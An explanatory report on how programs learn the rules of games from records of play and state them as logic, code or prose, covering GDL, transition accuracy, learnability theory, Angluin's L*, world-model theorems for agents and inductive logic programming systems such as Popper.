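# Learning the Rules of a Game from Play and Stating Them in Readable Form

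## What the rules of a game are, and what it takes to learn and state them

Learning the rules of a game from play means working out the rules of an unfamiliar game by watching or playing it, without being told them. Stating the rules in readable form means writing them in logic, program code or ordinary language, so that a person can inspect them without running the learner. Most game-playing programs do neither. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, chooses its moves by searching ahead, which it can do only because programmers supplied the rules. The AAAI, a society for artificial intelligence research, started a general game playing competition in 2005. Programs in the competition play unfamiliar games, but the organisers give them the complete rules before the first move. In *Inductive general game playing*, Cropper, Evans and Law (2019) reverse this task by giving a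 learner records of play and requiring it to produce the rules.

Work on this problem uses three kinds of program. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit the training data. What the network learns is stored in the weights, and people cannot read it directly. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, so it can write English or program code on request. A planner searches through sequences of moves in a model of the game before choosing one, and it needs rules to do this.

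### The parts of a game

Schiffel and Thielscher (2014), in *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information*, list what a complete game description has to provide: the players' names, the initial position, the legal moves and how they affect the position, and the criteria for ending and winning. He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)*, put much the same list into mathematical form. They treat a game as a system with six parts:

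- $R$, the players;
- $S_0$, the starting state;
- $l$, the legal moves, which settles for every state what each player may do;
- $u$, the transition function, which takes a state $S$ and the players' joint move $A$ and returns the next state, $u(A,S)$;
- $T$, the states in which the game is over;
- $g$, the payoffs, which give each player a value in a state.

Play begins in $S_0$. Each player picks a legal move, $u$ produces the next state, and this repeats until the game reaches a state in $T$. A transition consists of a state, a move and the state that follows. A record of play is a sequence of transitions, often called a trace or trajectory.

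The state of a game can include more than the arrangement of the pieces. In chess, a king that has moved can no longer castle, even if it has returned to its original square. Two positions that look identical can therefore allow different moves, so a learner that sees only the current board can't always tell which moves are legal.

The rules of a game are whatever fixes its six parts. Strategy is a way of choosing among the moves that the rules allow, so a change in strategy leaves the six parts the same. Under the Laws of Chess approved by FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, a bishop may move to any square along a diagonal on which it stands, but it may not pass over a piece on the way. Beginners also learn to bring their bishops out early, but the Laws don't require that, and a player may legally leave both bishops at home for thirty moves. The game-design textbook *Rules of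 Play* makes the same distinction with tic-tac-toe, where blocking an opponent who is about to complete a line is a rule of thumb and not part of the game's formal structure.

The distinction between rules and strategy is clear in principle, but a record of play can obscure it. If every game in a collection comes from strong players, moving bishops early may look as regular as moving them diagonally. Rule books also contain rules that fall outside the six parts. For example, FIDE requires players to make each move with one hand only, but no list of moves could reveal this rule because it never affects which position follows which.

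### The Game Description Language

The organisers of the 2005 competition used the Game Description Language (GDL) as a common format for giving rules to programs. A GDL state is a set of facts, such as "player 1 has score 0". The rules are logical statements from which a program can derive which moves are legal, what will be true next, and whether the game has ended. A few keywords have fixed meanings, but the author of a game description makes up all the other words, so two descriptions of the same game may have only those keywords in common.

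The other common format is a program. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, asks a language model to write five Python functions that together make up a playable game. Anything that predicts how an environment responds to actions is a world model, and a set of functions like this is an executable world model, or code world model, because a person can read it and a computer can run it. The two formats line up closely:

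| Part of the rules | GDL keyword | Python function | In a three-round game of rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | `init` | `initial_state` | Both scores and the round counter at 0 |
| Legal moves | `legal` | `legal_actions` | Stone, paper or scissors |
| Effects of moves | `next` | `apply_action` | The round's winner gains a point |
| End | `terminal` | `is_terminal` | Three rounds played |
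| Payoffs | `goal` | `returns` | Each player's score |

GDL has three more main keywords: `role` names a player, `true` marks a fact that holds now, and `does` marks the move a player has just made.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) explain in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* that a program using GDL discards the whole old state after each move and keeps only the facts that some `next` rule derives. A description of chess therefore needs rules for the pieces that stay where they are as well as for the one that moves.

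Standard GDL covers games with finitely many players and moves, no element of chance and no hidden information, so it can describe chess and Go but not backgammon or poker. Schiffel and Thielscher extended it with two keywords, `random`, which names a special player who chooses by chance, and `sees`, which controls what each player finds out, so that a card dealt face down is visible only to its owner.

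### Rock-paper-scissors, from record to rules

Suppose a learner watches one three-round game. The first and last rows below are example transitions from Cropper and colleagues, and the middle row is an invented round that joins them.

| State before (score, counter) | Player 1 | Player 2 | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0, counter 0 | stone | paper | 0–1, counter 1 |
| 0–1, counter 1 | scissors | stone | 0–2, counter 2 |
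| 0–2, counter 2 | paper | stone | 1–2, counter 3 |

Four lines of logic account for every change in the table:

```
next(step(N2))    :- true(step(N1)), succ(N1,N2).
next(score(P,N2)) :- true(score(P,N1)), succ(N1,N2), wins(P).
next(score(P,N))  :- true(score(P,N)), not wins(P).
wins(P)           :- does(P,A), does(Q,B), distinct(P,Q), beats(A,B).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a name starting with a capital letter stands for anything that fits. `succ(N1,N2)` holds when N2 is the number after N1. The first line raises the round counter by one, and the second gives the round's winner a point. The third line keeps the loser's score, which would otherwise be missing from the next state because GDL keeps only what a rule derives. The last line makes P the winner if P's move beats the move of a different player, Q.

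Cropper and colleagues give the learner the three `beats` facts (paper beats stone, and so on) and `succ`, but not `wins`, which the learner has to come up with itself. Their own reference solution is a little longer, with separate rules for draws and losses, but has the same effect.

The same rules in Python:

```
BEATS = {("paper","stone"), ("scissors","paper"), ("stone","scissors")}

def apply_action(state, a1, a2):
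    return {"p1": state["p1"] + ((a1, a2) in BEATS),
            "p2": state["p2"] + ((a2, a1) in BEATS),
            "step": state["step"] + 1}
```

Python counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so each player's score rises by one exactly when that player's move beats the other. In English, the rules say that both players choose at the same time, and that paper beats stone, stone beats scissors and scissors beat paper. The winner of the round gains one point, and a draw changes neither score. The counter goes up by one after each round.

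All three versions reproduce the table, but they also go well beyond it. The table has no draw and no round of scissors against paper, so anyone who filled in those cases from these three rounds alone would be guessing. The last row does rule out a rule that a person might assume from playground games, that the match stops as soon as one player has won twice.

### Watching and playing

A learner that plays the game, rather than only watching recorded play, can seek out situations missing from the record. In rock-paper-scissors, it could keep playing rock until its opponent did too, and so learn what happens in a draw.

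Osborn, Summerville and Mateas (2017), in *Automated Game Design Learning*, describe deliberate experiments of this kind on old Nintendo games. A program can find out which figure the player controls by starting several times from the same moment, holding left, holding right or doing nothing, and comparing how far each figure moves. It can find out whether gravity applies to a character by placing the character in mid-air and waiting. Osborn and colleagues stress that they are not seeking optimal play, and they care about rewards only for what they reveal about the game's design. An agent that is trying to win has less reason to experiment, because every experiment uses up moves.

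An agent can take part in a game without running experiments. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025), the agent plays a few complete games with random moves. It then gives the records of those games and a written description of the rules to a language model, which writes the game as Python code. The agent produces its own data, but because its moves are random, it never chooses one to answer a question about the rules.

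### Transition accuracy

The usual score for a learned set of rules is its transition accuracy. Take a sample of transitions from real games, feed each state and move to the learned rules, and count how often the predicted next state is the true one:

$$\text{transition accuracy} = \frac{\text{transitions predicted correctly}}{\text{transitions sampled}}$$

The rule "player 2 gains a point every round" scores two out of three on the three rounds above. The correct rules score three out of three, but so does a faulty version that gives both players a point for a draw, because the sample contains no draws. A perfect score therefore shows only that the rules agree with the sample. A rare rule, one that seldom comes into play, can be wrong or missing without lowering the score.

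Papers also differ in what they count, so the same learned rules could get different scores. Aguilar Martín compares next states, so a program with a wrong list of legal moves could still score perfectly. Lehrach and colleagues turn each recorded transition into automatic tests of states, rewards and the legality of moves, and report the share that pass.

Partial credit can be even more misleading. Świechowski and colleagues gave language models the GDL rules of 35 games and asked for the state that follows a given move. They scored the answers by the overlap between predicted and true facts, and by the share of states with every fact right. On Platform Jumpers, the open model Llama 3.3 70B reached an average overlap of 94 per cent but got no state completely right. Most facts in a large state stay the same from one move to the next, so a model can get a high overlap score by copying them.

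### Four different achievements

Saying that a machine "has learned the rules" can mean that it plays legally, that it contains the information in the rules, that it states rules, or that it states them correctly. Each of these can be true without the next being true.

A player can make only legal moves without holding any information about the rules. To generate test games, Aguilar Martín uses a player that receives the list of legal moves at every turn and picks one at random.

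Othello-GPT, by contrast, is a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes, it never received the rules and never saw a board. *Representation in large language models* (2025) puts its best rate of legal moves at 99.99 per cent. A version whose training games left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of all possible games, still managed 99.98 per cent, which makes it unlikely that the network had merely memorised games. The network is given no list of legal moves, so something inside it has to separate legal from illegal ones. But it can only output moves, so it cannot state the rules of Othello in words.

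People, too, can often do something well without being able to state its rules. In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a wit who makes good jokes and recognises bad ones but cannot give a recipe for them. Ryle rejected the idea that skilled performers must run through the relevant rules before acting, as if a chess player had to recite them before each move. If he was right, good play is poor evidence that the player could state the rules.

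*Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives a clear case of a stated rule that is wrong. It studies a language-model agent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without rules or stated goals. In the game LS20, the player has to make a key match a figure at the goal, and stepping on a white plus turns the key. The agent stepped on the plus, noticed the flash that signals a match, and concluded that it had collected the plus. Then it walked to the goal. The goal would open under either the true rule or the mistaken one, so success could not show the agent which was right, and it corrected itself only nine replies later. A human player at the same point stepped on the plus again. This undid the match and took extra moves, but it showed the player what the tile does.

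The same rule can be worded in many ways, which makes it harder to judge whether a stated rule is correct. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes chess-like games with hidden rules such as "Move any number of squares diagonally", and uses a second language model to judge whether the learner's version means the same. That rule would be incomplete for the bishop in real chess, because it omits the ban on passing over other pieces. A judge that compares only the general sense of two sentences might miss such an omission. Running the stated rules and comparing their predictions with real games is a stricter test, though it can only catch errors that show up in the sampled games.

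Having a correct statement of the rules does not guarantee correct play either. Świechowski and colleagues gave four models the true rules. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a fully correct next state in over 95 per cent of cases, but the models sometimes applied rules that were not in the description.

### Why readable form matters

People can examine a written rule before they rely on it. Someone who knows rock-paper-scissors would spot a line that wrongly awards both players a point for a draw, even if no recorded game included a draw. A programmer can run the Python version on new games and count its mistakes. Being able to check rules in these ways is also the basis for a broader argument that readable rules would help people oversee AI systems.

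Rules written in logic can also be used to prove facts about a game. He and colleagues give an example of a one-player game with one losing move and one winning move, in which no rule makes the winning move legal. A reader can see the fault in a game this small, and in a larger game a program can prove that no sequence of legal moves leads to a win. He and colleagues' method then searches for the smallest change to the rules that repairs the game. Such a proof holds only for the rules as written. Lehrach and colleagues attach the same condition to their learned programs, since a planner that takes its legal moves from the code will avoid illegal ones only if the code is correct.

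## Theory: how much of a game's rules can be recovered from play

A finite record of play always fits more than one set of rules. In chess, for example, when a pawn advances two squares from its starting position and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it as if it had advanced only one. This capture, called en passant, is legal only on the next move. If a second set of rules leaves out en passant but otherwise matches the full rules, any game in which the capture never becomes possible is legal under both, and the position after each move is the same under both. A learner that has only such games has no evidence for one set of rules over the other, however many games it has.

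Even if a player could have captured en passant but chose another move, the game fits both the rulebook that allows the capture and the one that doesn't. We can tell the two apart from that game only if the record also lists the legal moves at each turn.

Infinitely many rulebooks fit any finite record of play. One could match chess for the first thousand moves of a game and then let bishops jump like knights. A record of ordinary games would not contradict this rulebook, but most people would dismiss it as absurd because they prefer simple rules.

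In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke draws a more radical problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. He imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. The person's past sums all fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. With the two chess books, one really is in force, and the learner lacks the evidence to tell which. Kripke's sceptic doubts that even a complete record of the person's behaviour and thoughts would settle which rule the person had been following. Further written instructions don't help, because the person could apply those in more than one way too.

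This ambiguity matters little in practice for the rules of chess, because FIDE's text and the community of players settle disputes. It matters more for claims about which rules a player or a trained network follows. If en passant has never come up in a network's games, its past moves don't show whether it follows the full rules or a version without en passant.

### The chance of missing a rare rule

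Suppose a rule comes into play in a share $r$ of games. The chance that one game doesn't show it is $1-r$. If the games are independent, the chances multiply, so the chance that $N$ games never show the rule is

$$(1-r)^N \approx e^{-rN}.$$

If a rule arises in one game in 1,000, a learner has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it after 100 games, 37 per cent after 1,000 and 5 per cent after 3,000. For a rule that arises in a fraction $r$ of games, the learner needs about $3/r$ games to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

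En passant is more common than that. *I Analyzed 14 Million Chess Games*, a blog post on games from the website Lichess, counts 208,881 en passant captures in 13,948,545 games, or about 1.5 per hundred games. Repeats within one game should hardly affect this figure, because a database search reported in *En passant (Chess)* found only eight games with three en passant captures. Promoting a pawn to a bishop is much rarer. *The prevalence of underpromotion to rook or bishop*, a post on the Lichess forum, found it in 5,035 of the 10,680,708 rated standard games played there in January 2017.

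| Rule | Share of games | Chance of missing it in 100 games | In 1,000 games | Games needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En passant capture | 1 in 67 | 22% | under 0.001% | about 200 |
| Invented example | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | about 3,000 |
| Promotion to a bishop | 1 in 2,100 | 95% | 62% | about 6,400 |

These shares depend on who is playing as well as on the game. Spot checks in the forum post suggest that promotion to a bishop is usually a joke, played when the choice of piece makes no difference. Another post, *underpromotion statistics*, covers 14,043,483 games between players rated above 2000. Players promoted to something other than a queen in 23,948 of them, but this made sense in only 1,081 cases, according to analysis with the chess program Stockfish. If people made such promotions only when they helped, the rule would show up about once in 13,000 games, and a learner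 would need about 39,000 games to be fairly sure of seeing it.

Random play brings out different rules from human play. Labelle, in *Statistics on random chess games*, simulated 29.28 billion random games. About 12 per cent ended under the 75-move rule, an automatic draw after 75 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Human players seldom reach that point. A learner that needs to see every rule may therefore do better with a mixture of expert, casual and random games than with a larger collection of any one kind.

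The formula also overstates what a learner can recover, for two reasons. First, games by the same players with the same openings are not independent, so a thousand of them may hold less information than the formula assumes. Second, seeing a rule applied once is seldom enough to learn its conditions. One en passant capture shows that the move exists, but not that the right to make it lapses after one turn. Learning that requires evidence about moves that the rules forbid.

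### Negative examples

E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) studies a learner that receives examples one at a time and names a rule after each. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, it names the right rule and never changes its answer. Gold proved that learners given only positive examples, which are examples of what the rules allow, must fail on some very simple families of rules.

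No learner can identify every game in the following family from examples of legal play alone. In one game a player may pass at most once in a row, in another at most twice, in another at most three times, and so on without end. One further game has no limit on passing. If a learner can identify every game that has a limit, an opponent can show it single passes until it names a limit of one, then add runs of two passes until it names two, then runs of three, and so on forever. The whole series of examples comes from the game without a limit, but the learner never identifies that game because it keeps changing its answer.

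Negative examples remove the difficulty, because the learner can answer "no limit" until the game disallows a run of passes, and from then on give the smallest limit consistent with the examples so far.

Published chess games contain only legal moves, so a learner has only positive examples, which is the harder of Gold's two settings. Seeing one legal move doesn't show whether any other move is legal. An agent that plays for itself gets a negative example each time the game rejects a move, and a learner that only watches can get the same information from a record that lists every legal move at every turn. The effects of moves are easier to learn. In a game without chance, each state and move lead to exactly one next state, so seeing that state rules out all the others.

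### A preference for short rules

Another way to choose between rule books is to prefer the shorter one. Jorma Rissanen turned this preference into a method in 1978, under the name minimum description length. The learner picks the rules $H$ that minimise

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the rules, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to write down the record $D$ for a reader who already has the rules.

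The second term penalises rules that allow too much. A bishop in the middle of an empty board can reach 13 squares diagonally. A rule that lets it go to any of the other 63 squares might be shorter to write, but then each recorded move takes $\log_2 63 \approx 6.0$ bits instead of $\log_2 13 \approx 3.7$. The diagonal rule saves about 2.3 bits per move, so even if it takes 50 more bits to write, it gives a shorter total description after 22 moves. Moves that nobody makes count against a rule that allows them, which partly makes up for the lack of negative examples. But if strong players habitually avoid a legal move, the same calculation can favour a rule that forbids it.

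A preference for brevity can make rare rules harder to recover. As long as the record has no en passant captures, this preference favors the shorter chess rulebook, which wrongly omits en passant. Suppose the en passant rule takes 100 bits to write, and the shorter rulebook needs 20 bits to record each such capture as an exception. Including the rule then shortens the total description only from the sixth capture on, which takes about 400 games at the Lichess rate.

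Length also depends on the language the learner writes in. A game's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the game, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. But that amount can easily exceed the length of one rare rule, so learners that write in different languages may choose different rule books.

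### Learning by experiment

A learner that can ask questions does much better than one with a fixed set of records. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) gave an algorithm, $L^*$, that learns any finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads symbols. For a game, the symbols are moves. The learner may ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether a sequence of moves is legal. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a sequence on which it is wrong.

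One example is a game with a locked door and two moves. K turns the key, which unlocks a locked door or locks an unlocked one. W walks through the door and is legal only when the door is unlocked. The learner knows only the names of the moves.

1. The learner asks about the empty sequence, K and W. The first two are legal and W is not. W differs from the starting situation, so the learner records it as a second state. It then asks about W K and W W, which are both illegal.
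2. It proposes an automaton with two states, in which K is always legal and W never is. The teacher rejects this and gives K W as a counterexample.
3. The learner adds K and K W to its table and asks what happens after each. The empty sequence and K had looked alike, since both are legal. But W is illegal at the start and legal after K, so they can't be the same state. The learner adds a column to the table for "what if W follows?"
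4. The completed table has three different patterns of answers, which the learner takes as three states. It proposes the automaton, and the teacher accepts.

| Moves so far | Legal? | Legal if W follows? | What the state means |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | no | locked |
| K | yes | yes | unlocked |
| W | no | no | illegal |
| K W | yes | yes | unlocked |
| K K | yes | no | locked |
| K W K | yes | no | locked |
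| K W W | yes | yes | unlocked |
| W K | no | no | illegal |
| W W | no | no | illegal |

*Learning Automata* (2024), a set of course notes adapted from Angluin's paper, gives the two conditions behind these steps. The table must be closed, meaning every continuation matches a state already listed, and consistent, meaning sequences that look alike still look alike after any further move. Here the finished table covers fourteen sequences. The learner finds three states, but a person has to recognize that two of them mean "locked" and "unlocked", so the last column is not part of the algorithm's output.

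The number of questions grows only as a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. The task is much harder without questions, because finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of records is NP-complete, and no known method does it efficiently in every case. Even with questions, the polynomial guarantee is of little use for chess, which has more than $10^{40}$ positions, so a learner of chess needs rules that each cover many positions.

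Another difficulty is that an equivalence query needs a teacher who already has the rule book. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares such queries with learning from random samples, where the learner aims only to be probably approximately correct. In a game, the learner would test its rules on $N$ randomly chosen games and accept them if they make no mistakes. Rules that go wrong in a share $r$ of games pass this test with probability $(1-r)^N$. The test can therefore certify that errors are rare in games of the sampled kind, but not that a rule that seldom applies is right.

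### Learners that allow only what they have seen to be safe

Some learning methods allow for incomplete rules and are designed to make the errors harmless. They come from automated planning, where a program must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. An action model lists the conditions under which each action is possible and the effects it has. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) explains that if an action model is safe, any plan that works in it also works under the real, unknown rules.

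The basic method is to start with the strictest conditions and relax them only when the records require it. Suppose a learner has seen someone walk through a door twice. Both times the door was unlocked and it was daylight, but a lamp was on only once. The lamp doesn't matter, but daylight might, so the learner allows walking through the door only when it is unlocked and it is daylight. This rule is too strict, but it never permits an impossible action.

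Its drawback is that the planner may find no plan when one exists. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) proves that, under some assumptions, the chance of this falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of records. The method doesn't try to learn the exact rules, because even a simple environment, such as a combination lock, can force a learner to try exponentially many sequences. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) extends the method to general rules, such as one rule for all doors rather than one for each, and proves that the number of records needed grows only linearly with the potential size of the model. In tests on twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, the program learned the real action model every time from at most two records.

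Two records are far fewer than the thousands of games in the chess table, but a planning domain typically has only a handful of actions, and one plan can use most of them several times. Chess also has an opponent, and the guarantee covers only the learner's own actions. A cautious learner that has never seen en passant will never attempt it illegally, but its opponent can still play it, so a plan that depends on the opponent's replies can fail.

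### What a capable agent must have learned

Another line of theory starts from what an agent can do and works out what it must have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the full state.
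- Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that never changes.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent receives a goal as input, and its choices involve no randomness.
- For every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The number $n$ is the goal depth, and $\delta$ is the failure rate.

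The proof recovers each probability by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Both require the agent to go to state $s$ and take action $a$ a total of $n$ times. One goal is met if the action leads to $s'$ at most $r$ times, and the other if it leads there more than $r$ times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen, and a competent agent chooses the one it is more likely to achieve.

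Suppose the true probability of success is 0.3 and $n$ is 10. The chance of at most two successes is 38 per cent, so with $r=2$ the agent's best choice is "more than two". The chance of at most three is 65 per cent, so with $r=3$ its best choice is "at most three". Someone who asks the agent to choose for every $r$ from 0 to 10 will see it switch at $r=3$. The switching point is the median number of successes, which differs from $n$ times the probability by at most one. The questioner can therefore conclude that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.4, without watching the agent carry out any of the goals. With $n=100$ the range would be ten times narrower.

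An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ is the questioner's estimate, the theorem limits the error to

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the bound is about 0.11 at depth 50 and 0.011 at depth 5,000. For an outcome with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 50 is about 0.007, seven times the probability. Richens and colleagues point out that such an agent need not have learned about very unlikely outcomes.

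En passant is rare in a different sense, because the capture always works when it is legal but the position that allows it seldom comes up. The theorem covers such positions only because it assumes an agent that can reach any state on request and act there repeatedly. Such an agent does not face the shortage of evidence that a learner limited to game records does.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the many-step goals are essential, because nothing definite about the probabilities can be inferred from the choices of an agent that is perfect at one-step goals. To reach a state on the next move, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there.

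Competence at a single task also reveals little about a game's rules. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers a policy that is optimal for one reward in an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions. If every environment is equally likely beforehand, knowing the policy gives exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent that has learned only to win may therefore contain very little information about the rules.

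Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent cannot be competent at every goal if its choices depend only on the current state and the goal. Whatever fixed standard is set, the agent will fall below it on some sufficiently deep goal. They propose certifying an agent's knowledge one transition at a time instead. But their procedure takes the transition's true probability as an input, so it is better suited to checking an agent against known rules than to discovering unknown ones.

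However, the assumption may be stronger than the method needs. Richens and colleagues used only a small set of $n$ goals in their proof, and they tested the method on agents that broke the assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered deeper goals.

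### Chance and hidden state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices and to environments they can't fully see. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half, since otherwise an agent could toss a coin at every either-or choice and reveal nothing. The error still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

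Cifuentes also simplifies the goals, which originally combined a huge number of possible sequences because the successes could come in any order. If the agent doesn't randomise, it is enough to offer it a choice between one unbroken run of successes and one unbroken run of failures. A questioner can then recover the probability with an error of order $(\log n)/n$ by varying the lengths of the two runs.

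The result for hidden state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes acknowledges is odd. The goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The best policy is to make the right choice on the first move and then move at random until the required transitions have happened. If the goals referred to what the agent sees, it could perform perfectly without knowing the transition probabilities. Nayebi (2026) similarly concludes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that when part of the state is hidden, different underlying dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, and good performance doesn't reveal which are real. Card players usually face this problem because they judge their success by the cards and scores they eventually see.

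### From a table of probabilities to a rule book

The theorem gives a method for extracting a table of probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and next state, from an agent's choices, without examining its internal activity as a probe does. Whoever uses the method must already have names for all the states and actions to phrase the goals. Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, and make no claim about whether the agent uses it to plan or what the agent knows.

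Such a table covers only one of the six parts of a game, the transition function. It leaves out which states end the game and what the payoffs are, and the theorem doesn't define illegal moves separately. In a two-player game, the opponent also has to count as part of the environment. If each state is recorded after the opponent has replied, the table mixes the rules with the opponent's strategy. Unless starting a new game counts as a move, chess doesn't meet the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, because pawns never move backwards.

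Even a perfect table of transitions is hard to read. The three-round game of rock-paper-scissors has ten states in which play continues and nine pairs of moves in each, so its table has 90 lines. Four lines of logic describe the same transitions. If the match lasted ten rounds, the table would need 1,980 lines, while the four lines of logic would stay the same. To get from the table to the rules, a learner has to find the one pattern that all these transitions follow, and it needs concepts such as "score" and "beats" to express it.

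## Rule-learning programs tested on written records of play

Inductive logic programming searches records that already use terms like "score" and "beats" for a small set of logical rules that accounts for every example. The rules it produces have the same form as those in a GDL game description.

### Facts, examples and candidate rules

A learning task contains background facts, positive examples and negative examples. For one round of rock-paper-scissors, Cropper and colleagues supply as background the scores and the counter before the round, both players' moves, which move beats which, and the order of the numbers from 0 to 3. Suppose the score is 0–0, player 1 chooses rock and player 2 chooses paper. After the round, player 1 has 0 points, player 2 has 1, and the counter is at 1. These three facts are the positive examples. The negative examples are all the other values, such as player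 2 having 3 points.

Each round $i$ has its own background facts $B_i$, positive examples $E_i^+$ and negative examples $E_i^-$. The learner has to find one set of rules $H$ that works for every round:

$$B_i \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E_i^+, \qquad B_i \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E_i^-,$$

where $\models$ means "logically implies".

The learner's designers get negative examples by treating every fact missing from the record as false. This is safe for scores, because a player with one point can't also have three. For legal moves, it is safe only if the record lists every legal move. The records in the 2019 study list them all, because the program that generated the records had the true rules.

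The learner builds candidate rules from a list of permitted relations, such as `beats` and `succ`. Each condition or conclusion in a rule, such as `beats(A,B)`, is called a literal. Even short rules can be combined in too many ways to try them all. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) gives an example with eight relations and at most four literals and four variables per rule. This allows at least 3,183,545 rules and, since a learner may need any combination of them, at least $2^{3{,}183{,}545}$ sets of rules.

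### How Popper learns from failed candidates

Popper, a system that Cropper and Morel introduced in 2021, avoids most of this search by working out what each failure rules out. It repeats four steps:

1. Generate: a constraint solver produces a candidate that no earlier failure has excluded, starting with the smallest.
2. Test: the logic programming language Prolog runs the candidate on the examples.
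3. Combine: Popper keeps any candidate that implies at least one positive example and no negative ones, and looks for the smallest combination of these that covers all the positive examples.
4. Constrain: Popper turns what it learned from the test into new constraints for the solver.

For example, the three rounds of rock-paper-scissors at the start of this report give six positive examples for the scores, two after each round, and 18 negative ones. The candidate rules below are listed in a simplified order. Each has the conclusion `next_score(P,N)`, meaning that player P has N points after the round.

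| Candidate | Conditions | Correct scores implied (of 6) | Wrong scores implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Every score stays the same | `true_score(P,N)` | 3 | 3 |
| B. Every player gains a point | `true_score(P,M), succ(M,N)` | 3 | 3 |
| C. Every player loses a point | `true_score(P,M), succ(N,M)` | 0 | 2 |
| D. The winner gains a point | B, and `does(P,X), does(Q,Y), beats(X,Y)` | 3 | 0 |
| E. The loser's score stays the same | A, and `does(P,X), does(Q,Y), beats(Y,X)` | 3 | 0 |

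Candidate C implies none of the correct scores. Adding conditions to a rule can only reduce what it implies, so every narrower version of C also implies none of them. Popper can therefore discard all of these versions, such as "a beaten player loses a point" and "a player who chooses stone loses a point", without testing them.

Candidate B fails differently, because it gives points to players who didn't earn them. Adding more rules can't take those points away, so Popper excludes every set of rules that contains B. But adding conditions to B itself might remove the mistakes, so Popper keeps B's narrower versions, including D, in the search.

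D and E together give all six correct scores and no wrong ones. Popper then keeps searching until it has shown that no smaller set of rules gives the same scores, or until time runs out.

However, D and E misstate the rules of rock-paper-scissors. Neither rule applies in a draw, so both players' scores would be missing from the next GDL state. The three rounds contain no draw, so the test does not expose this fault.

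### Piece movements as finite automata

An older approach makes the search much smaller by limiting the kinds of games in advance. Björnsson, in *Learning Rules of Simplified Boardgames by Observing* (2012), defined a class of two-player games on a rectangular board. On each turn, a player moves one piece to another square and captures whatever stands there. A player wins by getting a certain type of piece to a goal square, and loses if unable to move. A piece's moves may depend on the pieces around it, but not on its own position on the board.

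Björnsson describes each move as a series of steps. Each step gives a direction and what is on the square: nothing, a piece of the player's own, or an enemy piece. The learner then builds one finite automaton for each type of piece. For a rook that can only slide forwards, the finished automaton has three states:

| State | If the next square is empty | If it holds an enemy piece | Can the move end here? |
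|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to Sliding | go to Captured | no |
| Sliding | stay in Sliding | go to Captured | yes |
| Captured | no further step | no further step | yes |

The learner starts with a tree that contains exactly the moves in the records, say slides of up to four squares. It then tries merging pairs of nearby states. Merging the states for "one square forward" and "two squares forward" creates a loop that allows slides of any length, including ones nobody has played. The learner accepts a merge only if the automaton still agrees with the records, and it searches for the smallest automaton that does.

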